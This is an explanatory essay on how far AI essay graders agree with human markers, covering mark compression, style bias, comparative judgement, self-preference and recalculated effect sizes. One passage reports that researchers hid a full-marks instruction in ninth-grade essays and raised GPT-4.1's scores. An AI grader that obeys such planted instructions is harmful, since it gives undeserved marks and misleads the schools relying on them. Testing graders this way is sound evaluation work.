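Researchers test how far a machine grader can be trusted by comparing its marks with experts' marks on the same student essays. OpRaise, a project led from the University of Cambridge, did this in *AI in University Assessment*, using 761 psychology essays that 125 students from three English universities volunteered. The essays already had official marks, and Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them again out of 100.

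The researchers tried 27 prompts with each model on a fifth of the essays, then used each model's best prompt on the rest. The full results are in a later paper by Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*. This table compares a weighted average of the three models' marks with the official marks.

| University | Same degree class | Average difference in marks | Rank correlation |
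|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.68 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.48 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.39 |

Corsi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which correlations between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. By that standard, the models did about as well as a second human marker at Cambridge, but not at Manchester Metropolitan. At Manchester, they agreed with the official class 35% of the time, which is very poor. A grader that gave every essay an upper second would have agreed 36% of the time, because 36% of the essays had official marks in the 60s.

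Including the full rubric in the prompt didn't make any model more accurate, and it increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 points. The best prompt also differed between models. A researcher who checks a grader on one set of essays therefore can't assume it will work as well on another.

### The pull towards middle marks

All three models gave too many middling marks. Essays that people had marked below 50 got about 12 points too many on average, and first-class essays got about 12 too few. A 10-point difference between two essays' official marks predicted a difference of only 2.5 to 3 points between their machine marks.

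Some of this would happen with any second marker. If one person gives an essay 45, chance probably lowered the mark a little, and another person would tend to give it more. If two people's marks have the same spread and a correlation of 0.6, a 10-point gap in one set predicts a 6-point gap in the other. The models reduced the gap to 3 points or less, so human inconsistency is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

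Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found the same pattern in 50 first-year bioscience essays, using GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant. The machine marks differed little even between essays that human markers considered very different. The researchers' statistical model predicts a machine mark of about 66 for an essay that a person gave 50, and about 67 for one that a person gave 80.

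Only one person had marked each essay, and the researchers deliberately included more essays with very high or very low marks than a random sample would contain. Both probably make the models' tendency to give middling marks look stronger than it is. But chance variation in the models' marks can't explain the tendency, because both models gave fairly similar marks when they graded 15 of the essays five times.

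GPT-5.1's marks also depended on how the researchers gave it the essays. With the same essays and rubric, its average was 3.6 points below the human average of 66.1 when it marked the essays separately, and 7.3 points above when it marked them all in one continuous chat. The difference of almost 11 points is more than a whole degree class. Supplying human marks as examples, with or without written feedback, brought only modest and inconsistent improvements.

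If a machine grader pulls all marks towards the middle, it will understate any real difference between generated and student essays. This makes the perfect scores in Estonia a little surprising. Perhaps it is easier to give full marks on nine short scales than to give 95 out of 100, or perhaps GPT-4.1 favoured its own essays. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Averaging several models to cancel out such errors didn't reliably beat the best single model in the OpRaise data, because all three made similar mistakes. They erred in the same direction on 63% of the essays, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. They also agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they were least accurate. So high agreement between models, like that among the leading models on the Thai bar answers, doesn't establish that their marks are right.

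### Vocabulary, sentence structure and length

OpRaise concluded that the models were too sensitive to language. Features of the writing, together with the student's university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the three models' average marks but only 11.1% of the variation in human marks. Averaging removes some random variation, which explains part of the difference, but the figure was still 32% to 37% for each model alone.

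The table shows roughly how many points a mark rises when an essay is one standard deviation higher on each group of features, calculated from the coefficients that Corsi and colleagues published.

| Feature | Human marks | Combined machine marks |
|---|---|---|
| Richer, more varied vocabulary | +1.6 | +2.1 |
| More complex sentences | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| Greater length and density of information | +2.3 | +1.9 |

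Extra length raised an essay's mark slightly less when models graded it than when people did. Length still explains a larger share of the variation in the models' marks, because those marks vary less overall. The clearest difference is that only the models rewarded complex sentences.

These effects are small on a 100-point scale, but they matter for comparisons because generated essays often have the features that raise machine scores. In the Passau study, both ChatGPT models used more complex sentences than the students, and GPT-4 also had a more varied vocabulary. If the effects hold for generated essays, a machine grader might give them an extra point or two for style, which is too little to explain a lead as large as the one in Estonia.

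Jadhav (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, added grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing to student answers and had two models grade them. The changes had little effect in mathematics and programming, but they lowered essay marks by between 0.64 and 4.25 standard deviations, despite instructions not to penalise style. A machine grader could therefore exaggerate the gap between fluent generated essays and essays by students writing in a second language. Human markers may do this too, and the experiment doesn't show which would exaggerate the gap more.

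### Choosing the better of two essays

Machine grading has produced its best results with comparative judgement, in which a judge reads two pieces of writing and picks the better one. A statistical model then uses many such choices to give each piece a score, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses.

No More Marking, a British company that runs writing assessments for schools, first asked language models to score one piece at a time. It found that they made baffling errors and often disagreed with people. The company then asked the models to choose the better of two pieces. Its *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* covers about 70,000 pieces by pupils in Years 7 to 9, who are mostly aged 11 to 14. The models agreed with 83% of the 133,983 choices teachers made between pairs.

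Two people agree with each other only slightly more often than a person and a machine do. Christodoulou and Wheadon's *The black box of AI assessment* puts the usual figure for two people at about 85%, while Schools Week reports 87% for an earlier assessment of Year 7 pupils. Half of the disagreements between people and machines were 15 points or less, on a scale that runs from about 300 to 700. The company says that all the very large disagreements it has found were human errors, such as a teacher being put off by bad handwriting.

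Pupils' results across successive assessments also provide evidence, because pupils who do well on one assessment of writing ability should usually do well on the next. No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects* reports a correlation of at least 0.7 between successive assessments when people compared pieces in pairs, and 0.5 when machines scored one piece at a time. The company reports that the correlations were high again when machines compared pieces in pairs.

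The tendency to favour middling marks also seems weaker in comparisons, which makes sense because a choice between two essays has no middle mark. In a Year 3 assessment, some schools used machine judges and others used only human judges. Both groups averaged 493, but the standard deviation was 39 with machine judges and 46 with only human judges. The schools chose their own method, so the pupils may have differed. A slightly narrower spread could also be an improvement if the machine judges made fewer random errors.

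No More Marking sells this service and decided for itself which disagreements were human errors, so independent tests would be valuable. But the samples are very large, and the results are much better than OpRaise's, perhaps because school writing is easier to judge than university psychology. On history essays, which also test knowledge of the subject, agreement with teachers fell to 77%. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* that how well machine marking works depends heavily on the task.

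NZQA, which runs New Zealand's national school qualifications, also uses mach scoring for individual pieces in its writing test and sends some scripts to people for further marking (NZQA, 2026). An outside review found this arrangement fit for purpose, with no substantial differences in human–machine agreement by gender, ethnicity or socioeconomic group.

All of this evidence concerns student writing. A grader that agrees well with people on human essays can still overrate generated ones, as e-rater did on the GRE. Judging essays in pairs might not solve the problem, since a judge biased toward machine writing can choose the generated essay each time.

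Deliberate manipulation is another risk. Christodoulou writes that she can't find a way to trick No More Marking's judges into giving undeserved top marks. GPT-4.1 was much easier to fool in Estonia, where Karjus and colleagues inserted an instruction to give full marks into 100 ninth-grade essays and the scores rose by an average of 6.4 points out of 27.

### Do models favour machine writing?

If a model scores its own essays higher than students' essays, that isn't necessarily bias, because its essays may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing a model's scores with independent judgements of quality. Researchers could do the same for essays by using human marks:

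favouritism = (machine mark − human mark for generated essays) − (machine mark − human mark for student essays)

In Estonia, the second difference was about 4.25 points. The first difference is unknown because no person marked the generated essays, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4.1 favoured its own work.

Other studies provide some evidence of favouritism. Inoshita and colleagues cite research by Bevilacqua and colleagues in which machine essay graders tended to rate GPT's text above human text. They also cite a possible explanation from Wataoka and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. One model can often easily predict another's text, so this could lead a grader to favour other models' writing as well as its own.

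Experiments on "AI–AI bias" by Laurito, Davis and colleagues provide a test of whether models prefer their own writing in particular or machine writing in general. Models chose between products, academic papers and films described by people or by models, and favoured those with machine-written descriptions. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses the results by which model wrote each description and which model made the choice. If models particularly favoured their own writing, the preference would be strongest where the writer and the chooser were the same. The reanalysis found that models shared a preference for machine writing, but did not detect an additional preference for their own.

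*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found little bias among model judges toward their own families. The judges compared feedback that smaller models had written. Gemma and Llama chose feedback from their own families 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points more often than the other judges did. Qwen chose its own family's feedback 2.8 points less often.

None of these experiments compared student and generated essays that human markers had scored as equally good, so the size of any bias in essay grading remains uncertain. But the reanalysis suggests that a common precaution, using one company's model to grade another's essays, may not help much. If Gemini favors machine-written text as GPT-4.1 does, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini as the grader would not remove the bias.

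## What one effect size can support about model capability

Comparisons of essay marks, whether given by people or machines, usually end in an effect size such as Cohen's d, which is easy to mistake for a measure of how well models write. In the Passau study, the largest d reported for the teachers' marks is 1.43, for GPT-4's lead over the students in language mastery. But the paper's averages and standard deviations give a d of about 1.09. The likely reason for the mismatch also affects how we should read other effect sizes.

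### Two effect sizes from the same marks

The students averaged 3.90 for language mastery (SD 1.37), and GPT-4 averaged 5.25 (SD 1.08). The gap is 1.35 points and the pooled standard deviation is √((1.37² + 1.08²)/2) = 1.234, so d = 1.35/1.234 = 1.09. The same calculation for topic and completeness gives 0.96/1.213 = 0.79, but Herbold and colleagues report 1.09.

The table repeats this for all seven criteria. The last two columns use the bell-curve formula, Φ(d/√2), to convert each value of d into the chance that a generated essay gets the higher mark in a random pairing. These chances are approximate because marks are whole numbers from 0 to 6 and often tie.

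| Criterion | GPT-4's lead | d, recalculated | d, reported | Chance, recalculated | Chance, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and completeness | 0.96 | 0.79 | 1.09 | 71% | 78% |
| Logic and composition | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.20 | 73% | 80% |
| Expressiveness and comprehensiveness | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 69% | 73% |
| Language mastery | 1.35 | 1.09 | 1.43 | 78% | 84% |
| Complexity | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 70% | 76% |
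| Vocabulary and text linking | 1.03 | 0.92 | 1.27 | 74% | 82% |
| Language constructs | 0.93 | 0.84 | 1.15 | 72% | 79% |

The reported values are 29% to 38% higher than the recalculated ones, which is far too much for rounding to explain. Using only one group's standard deviation doesn't explain the difference either, because you have to divide a gap of 1.35 by about 0.94 to get 1.43, and the smallest standard deviation for any set of marks in the paper is 1.01.

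The researchers probably averaged the two or three marks for each essay, then divided the gap between the groups of essays by the spread of those averages. When a harsh teacher and a generous one mark the same essay, their average falls between their two marks, so averages are less spread out than single marks. The gap stays the same, so d is larger.

The paper's p-values fit this explanation. For expressiveness, GPT-3.5's lead has a p-value of 0.008 after correction for the 42 tests the group ran. If the group had tested roughly 220 separate marks on each side, a gap of that size would have a p-value of about 0.00002, which is still below 0.001 when multiplied by 42. With 90 essay averages on each side, the corrected value should be up to about 0.008. This is still an inference, since the paper doesn't report which spread the group used, but anyone could settle the matter by running the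 public analysis code.

Both versions of d are correct, but they measure different things. The recalculated 78% for language mastery is roughly the chance that one teacher's mark for a generated essay is higher than one teacher's mark for a student essay. The 84% applies to marks averaged over two or three teachers. The lower figure is more relevant to a student deciding whether to hand in ChatGPT's work, because usually only one teacher will mark it.

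The effect of averaging can be much larger than this. In *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) reanalysed an experiment in which 1,020 people decided whether strings of letters were English words. People were about 16 milliseconds faster when a similar string had flashed up just before the word. Compared with the spread of single reaction times, that is a tiny effect (d = 0.087). If you first average each person's times over all 420 words, d is 0.87, and if you instead average each word's times over all the people, it is 1.24. The same 16-millisecond difference can therefore be negligible or large by Cohen's standards, depending on whether and how the times are averaged.

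GPT-4 still leads in the Passau study after the recalculation. The smallest recalculated value of d in the table is 0.68, while Brysbaert and Stevens put a typical effect in psychology at 0.4. But the size of d depends partly on how many teachers marked each essay, which has nothing to do with ChatGPT.

### What the agreement figures imply

The averaging explanation conflicts with the paper's figure for agreement between teachers. If teachers agreed almost perfectly, averaging their marks would hardly change the spread, because there would be little disagreement to cancel out.

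For k markers whose marks correlate at r, the spread of the averages is

spread of single marks × √((1 + (k − 1)r)/k)

In the Passau study, the effective number of markers per essay (k) is about 2.3, since 144 essays had two markers and 121 had three. If the reported alpha of 0.95 for topic and completeness describes the average of 2.3 markers, r is about 0.89, and averaging would raise d by only 3%, from 0.79 to 0.82. For language mastery, with an alpha of 0.89, d would rise by 7%, from 1.09 to 1.17. Neither increase brings d close to the reported value.

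For the reported effect sizes to hold, the correlation between two teachers' marks for the same essay would have to be about 0.16 for topic and completeness and 0.27 for language mastery. Agreement that weak isn't absurd for teachers of many subjects who had five minutes per essay.

Herbold and colleagues set out to calculate alpha separately for the students, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to see how reliable the marks were for each. Yet on each of the seven criteria, the three sources have the same alpha to two decimal places. This would be very unlikely by chance, because the three sets of marks have different averages and spreads. Perhaps the researchers calculated one alpha for each criterion from all the essays and entered it three times.

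But that wouldn't explain why the values are so high. The usual formula for alpha assumes that the same markers scored every essay, whereas in Passau each of the 111 teachers marked only six of the 270 essays. How the group's software handled the missing marks could greatly affect the alphas. Again, the public data could settle this, and until somebody checks, it seems unwise to rely on them.

This weakens the paper's argument that, because agreement was high, other markers would probably have reached similar results. If two teachers' marks for the same essay correlate at only about 0.2, we can't trust the mark given to any one essay, and the agreement figures are no evidence that a different kind of marker would have shared these teachers' standards.

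The gap between the averages still holds, though. The teachers received essays at random and each group's average includes about 220 marks, so differences in harshness mostly cancel out. For topic and completeness, GPT-4 leads by 0.96 points, with a margin of error of roughly a quarter of a point either way.

Weak agreement among teachers would also mean that having more of them mark each essay could raise d substantially. With ten teachers per essay instead of two or three, the same formula gives a d of about 1.6 for topic and completeness, up from 0.79 for single marks, even though the essays are the same.

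### New topics, students, prompts and markers

That quarter-point margin shows roughly how much the lead might change if the group repeated the study with more essays from the same forum, more teachers from the same sort of course, and the same one-line prompt. It doesn't cover other students, other topics or other ways of using ChatGPT, which people want to know about when they read that models outperform students.

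Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1973, when the psycholinguist Herbert Clark pointed out that testing many people on a few words lets you generalise to new people, but not to new words. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni argues in *The generalizability crisis* (2020) that his field still hasn't absorbed the point. Researchers routinely treat the people in an experiment as a sample from a larger population, but few do the same for the stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they clearly mean their conclusions to cover new ones. This can produce many more false positives than the statistics indicate.

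In an essay comparison, at least four things vary. If we ignore the ways they interact, the uncertainty about the model's average lead is roughly

uncertainty² = T²/topics + S²/students + P²/prompts + M²/markers

T is how much the lead typically changes from one topic to another, and S, P and M measure the same variation across students, prompts and markers. The square of each is divided by the number of topics, students, prompts or markers sampled. If a study uses only one prompt, P² is divided by 1, however many essays and markers it has.

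Passau covered a good number of topics (90) but used only one prompt, so its data can't show how large P is. The La Trobe study of digital health assignments gives a rough idea. Three ways of prompting GPT-4 produced averages of 57%, 66% and 72%, which have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, or 0.45 on Passau's scale of 0 to 6. For topic and completeness, the standard error (the typical size of the error) from the choice of essays and teachers is about 0.13. Including the variation between prompts raises it to √(0.13² + 0.45²) = 0.47.

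Marking ten times as many essays from the same prompt would reduce this uncertainty only from 0.47 to 0.45. Writing ten prompts and using each for nine of the 90 topics would have reduced it to about 0.19 without any extra marking.

The 0.45 is a crude figure because La Trobe had only one essay for each combination of task and method, so some of the variation is luck. The plain request did worst of the three methods there, so if Passau's one-line prompt misrepresents GPT-4's ability, it probably understates it. A researcher who only wants to know what a student gets by typing in the title doesn't need to test ten prompts, just that one.

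The same reasoning applies to the students, whose 90 essays are a decent sample of what people posted on one forum. Another thousand from the same place would give a very precise estimate of the forum's average, but they wouldn't show how a class in Hanover or Manchester would have done.

The GRE study used only two topics, and two thousand more essays on the same pair wouldn't make up for that. Brysbaert and Stevens, drawing on work by Westfall, Judd and Kenny, explain that if an experiment has too few stimuli (here, topics), the number of participants it needs can rise to infinity. A replication should therefore use new topics too. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends drawing new stimuli in the same way as new participants, and often more of them than the original study used.

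### Three questions from the Thai bar

The Thai mock exam shows how wide the uncertainty can be with few questions. On average, the eight models scored 0.86 of a point out of 10 below the human candidates on the first question, 0.80 above them on the second and 1.14 above them on the third. These gaps are differences in raw marks, but Akarajaradwong and colleagues label them with the Greek letter delta, so a reader used to effect sizes could mistake 1.14 for a very large d. The models' marks on the third question had a standard deviation of about 2.1, so if the human marks varied as much, d would be only about 0.5.

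The three gaps average 0.36 and have a standard deviation of 1.07. If we treat the questions as a random sample of those the examiners might have set, the 95% confidence interval for the average lead is

0.36 ± 4.30 × 1.07/√3 = −2.3 to +3.0

The multiplier of 4.30 is so large because three numbers give a poor estimate of their own spread. Over a three-question exam, the interval runs from about 7 points behind the human candidates to 9 points ahead, and the human average was 12. The plausible range for a single new question is wider per question, from 5.0 points behind to 5.7 ahead.

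The swing between questions could be due entirely to which models the researchers entered. The eight models' marks on the first question ranged from 0 to 9, so their average has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The change of examiner from one question to the next may also have contributed. The swing therefore doesn't prove that some questions suit models and others suit people.

Adding candidates would make the three gaps more precise, but we would need more questions to learn about the exam as a whole. If the spread between questions stayed at about 1.07, it would take around 20 questions to estimate the average lead to within half a point. The real exam has 40, which is enough for a research group that could afford the marking.

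### From forum users to "humans"

Descriptions of the Passau result have changed several times. The key findings in both versions of the paper compare the models with users of one online forum. In the abstract of the April 2023 preprint, Herbold and colleagues go much further, concluding that "models like ChatGPT outperform humans in generating argumentative essays". In the discussion, they repeat without qualification that ChatGPT outperforms humans significantly.

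The journal version, published six months later, is more careful. Herbold and colleagues removed the sentence about humans from the abstract, and in the discussion they compare ChatGPT with "the human-written essays". The preprint concluded that students in general could easily improve their grades by using ChatGPT. The journal version says that the results show this for non-native speakers and that it might also be true of native speakers. It also adds the passage saying that graduates and experts would probably have narrowed the gap.

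A month after publication, the university's press release, by Haimerl, broadened the claim again. Its headline was "ChatGPT writes the better school essays", and it says that the researchers "concluded that the machine writes the better English essays". It mentions the forum only near the end, in a paragraph about the research team.

This is a fairly mild case, since the press release says the comparison was with secondary-school students. But to accept the short version, a reader has to assume that forum users represent school students, that school students represent people in general, that "rated higher by these teachers" means "better", and that two versions of ChatGPT from one day in March 2023 represent a whole kind of model.

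The last step is the easiest to check. Herbold and colleagues predicted that the trends in quality should hold for models of comparable size and training, such as Google's Bard and two smaller models, which they hadn't tested. Results from the GRE study support this quite well, since Bard and most of the smaller models also scored above the average test-taker. The step to people in general has much less support, because Oxford undergraduates scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on Old English poetry.

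### What a success or a failure proves

Capability claims are about what a model can do, not just what it did on the one occasion that a score records. Successes and failures don't support these claims equally well.

Some of GPT-4o's essays scored 6, which shows that a language model can write an essay that a trained GRE rater would give full marks, even though most of its essays scored lower. A low mark doesn't show that a model can't do better, because a different prompt might have produced a better essay. Better prompts raised GPT-4's marks at La Trobe, and adding a sentence about recent case law to the prompt might have raised o3's grade on its worst law exam.

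Psychologists distinguish performance from competence. Someone who knows how to do a task may still fail at it because of tiredness, unclear instructions or another obstacle that has little to do with the ability. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Chaz Firestone argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction. He focuses mainly on image recognition, where a machine's strange mistakes can seem to prove that it lacks some basic ability.

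Successes also need careful interpretation. A person may have done part of the work, as when the Durham physicists suggested which theory GPT-4 should discuss. If the essay was the best of a hundred attempts, it shows that the model can produce such an essay, but not that the model can pick it out from the rest. The training data might also have included a very similar essay.

Even a clean success shows only that the model can do what earned the marks. If a rubric rewards tidy paragraphs and correct grammar, a high score demonstrates those skills but is weaker evidence of reasoning, because a writer can get many of the same marks without it. The Thai exam is more informative about reasoning because it caps marks for a wrong conclusion.

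The claim that GPT-4 can write an essay that beats most of these students is also much weaker than the claim that it usually does. To support the stronger claim, researchers need many attempts and have to count the bad ones. Herbold and colleagues acknowledge that some generated essays received low marks on content, although the average was high. How often this happens matters to a student who can use only one essay.

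### Excuses for both sides

If we excuse a model's failure because of a bad prompt, we should make the same allowance for students who wrote under bad conditions. The GRE test-takers had 30 minutes. Many of the Passau writers were struggling with a second language, and some of the Estonian students wrote a poem or just a title because the exam was a trial. One weak essay written under such conditions doesn't show that a student can't argue, so a comparison group's low average is a poor measure of what those students could do at their best.

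Firestone calls for "species-fair" comparisons, which try to remove obstacles that affect only one side. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* similarly recommends that researchers comparing people with computer-vision programs design the test around how the two differ. For example, a program can repeat a task any number of times without getting tired, unlike people. People also can't set aside everything else they know, while a program may have only the skills its developers trained it to have.

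Some of this is easy to do for essays. Researchers can show the rubric to both the students and the model, or to neither. They can ask both for the same number of words, and compare one attempt from each or the best of three from each. Paying students for good marks would solve some of the motivation problems.

Other differences are harder to remove, and it isn't always clear that we should try. A model writes an essay in seconds, so allowing it 30 minutes makes no difference, but a student's essay would change a great deal if they had a week to write it. A model has also read far more than any student, which you could see as an unfair advantage or as the thing you want to measure.

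Which differences a study should remove depends on the claim it is testing. A university that wants to know whether its take-home exams are safe should leave students as rushed as they normally are in the exam, as the Reading study did. Someone who wants to know whether models argue better than people should give the students time, a familiar language and a reason to care. None of the rating studies gave its students all three, so their results are better for estimating what mark a copied essay would get than for comparing the abilities of people and models.

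### How quickly the scores date

The results also have dates attached. Herbold and colleagues call ChatGPT a moving target, and their result is now more than three years old.

If GPT-4 could write a good GRE essay in 2023, later models almost certainly can too, with occasional exceptions such as the newer OpenAI model that scored below GPT-4 at La Trobe. But a failure from 2023 is hardly evidence about current models, given how quickly models' grades rose at Maryland's law school. Anyone who cites an early study to show that models can't analyse a text or use a source properly should at least repeat the test on a current model.

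The size of a lead soon goes out of date, and the marking scale may be too short to measure later gains. The Passau students averaged 3.90 for language mastery on a scale that stops at 6, so no model could lead them by more than 2.10 points. GPT-4 already led by 1.35. A far better writer, human or machine, might score barely higher than GPT-4 for language.

Students and markers also change as they get used to ChatGPT, so effect sizes from 2023 and 2026 can differ even if the model is the same.

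### Pooling the effect sizes

A meta-analysis can get past the limits of a single study by averaging the effect sizes from many studies and measuring how much they vary. Brysbaert and Stevens warn that this can go wrong if each effect size depends on how many observations the researchers averaged. Essay studies have this problem, as some of the comparisons in earlier sections show.

| Comparison | Model's lead | Spread used | d |
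|---|---|---|---|
| Passau, GPT-4 | 0.99 out of 6 | Single teachers' marks, averaged over criteria | 0.8 |
| GRE, GPT-4 | 1.09 out of 6 | Test-takers' official scores | 1.3 |
| Korea, four models | 18.35 out of 100 | Totals of six students | 1.5 |
| Thai bar, eight models | 1.08 out of 30 | Totals over three questions | 0.2 |
| Oxford, GPT-4 | −3.1 out of 100 | Single marks | −0.4 |

The Passau figure would be about 1.1 if we averaged the effect sizes the group reported. The Korean figure depends on the spread among six students from three school levels. If the six had come from the same class, their scores would probably have been closer together, and d could have been larger for the same gap.

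The unweighted average of the five values is about 0.7, a medium effect by Cohen's benchmarks. This average is misleading because the studies range from a clear lead for the students to a very large lead for the models. It also depends on which studies get done. If the next five studies all used first-year English at Oxford, the average would fall even though the models and students had not changed.

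The variation between studies in a meta-analysis can be more useful than the average. The meta-analysis of persuasion experiments found almost no difference overall between people and models, but results varied widely between studies, so "no difference" describes few of them well. With enough essay studies, researchers could check whether the models' lead shrinks with older students or with topics that need course knowledge. They would first have to recalculate every effect size in the same way, preferably from single marks, and record how many prompts and topics each one was based on.

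### The case for generalising

The best reason to generalise is that very different studies found the same thing. On general topics, models outscored the typical student in Passau, on the GRE and in Korea, and each study avoids a problem found in another.

The Passau students wrote in a second language, while the Korean students wrote in Korean. The Passau teachers had just attended a lecture on ChatGPT, but the GRE raters did not know that a machine had written any of the essays. In Passau and Korea, the same people marked the student and generated essays, while the GRE comparison uses official averages from a different marking procedure. There were six student essays in Korea and 90 in Passau, and the GRE average comes from more than 900,000 people.

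Dismissing all three results therefore requires a separate explanation for each, and each must account for a large advantage to the models. That's possible, but much less likely than the simpler explanation that these models earn higher marks than the average student on this kind of topic. The Reading result makes separate explanations even less likely because its markers knew nothing about the experiment, although most of those submissions were short answers.

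This argument supports the direction of the difference better than its size, and it doesn't extend to every task. Durham's physics students and Oxford's English students scored slightly higher than GPT-4, so the results stop agreeing when the students are stronger and the work is tied to a course.

Agreement between the studies also doesn't rule out a flaw that they all share. The criteria in Passau, on the GRE and in Korea all gave credit for correct language, at which models excel. Removing those marks in Passau and Korea reduces the models' lead without eliminating it. But fluent English may also have raised the marks for argument, and none of the three research groups tested how much.
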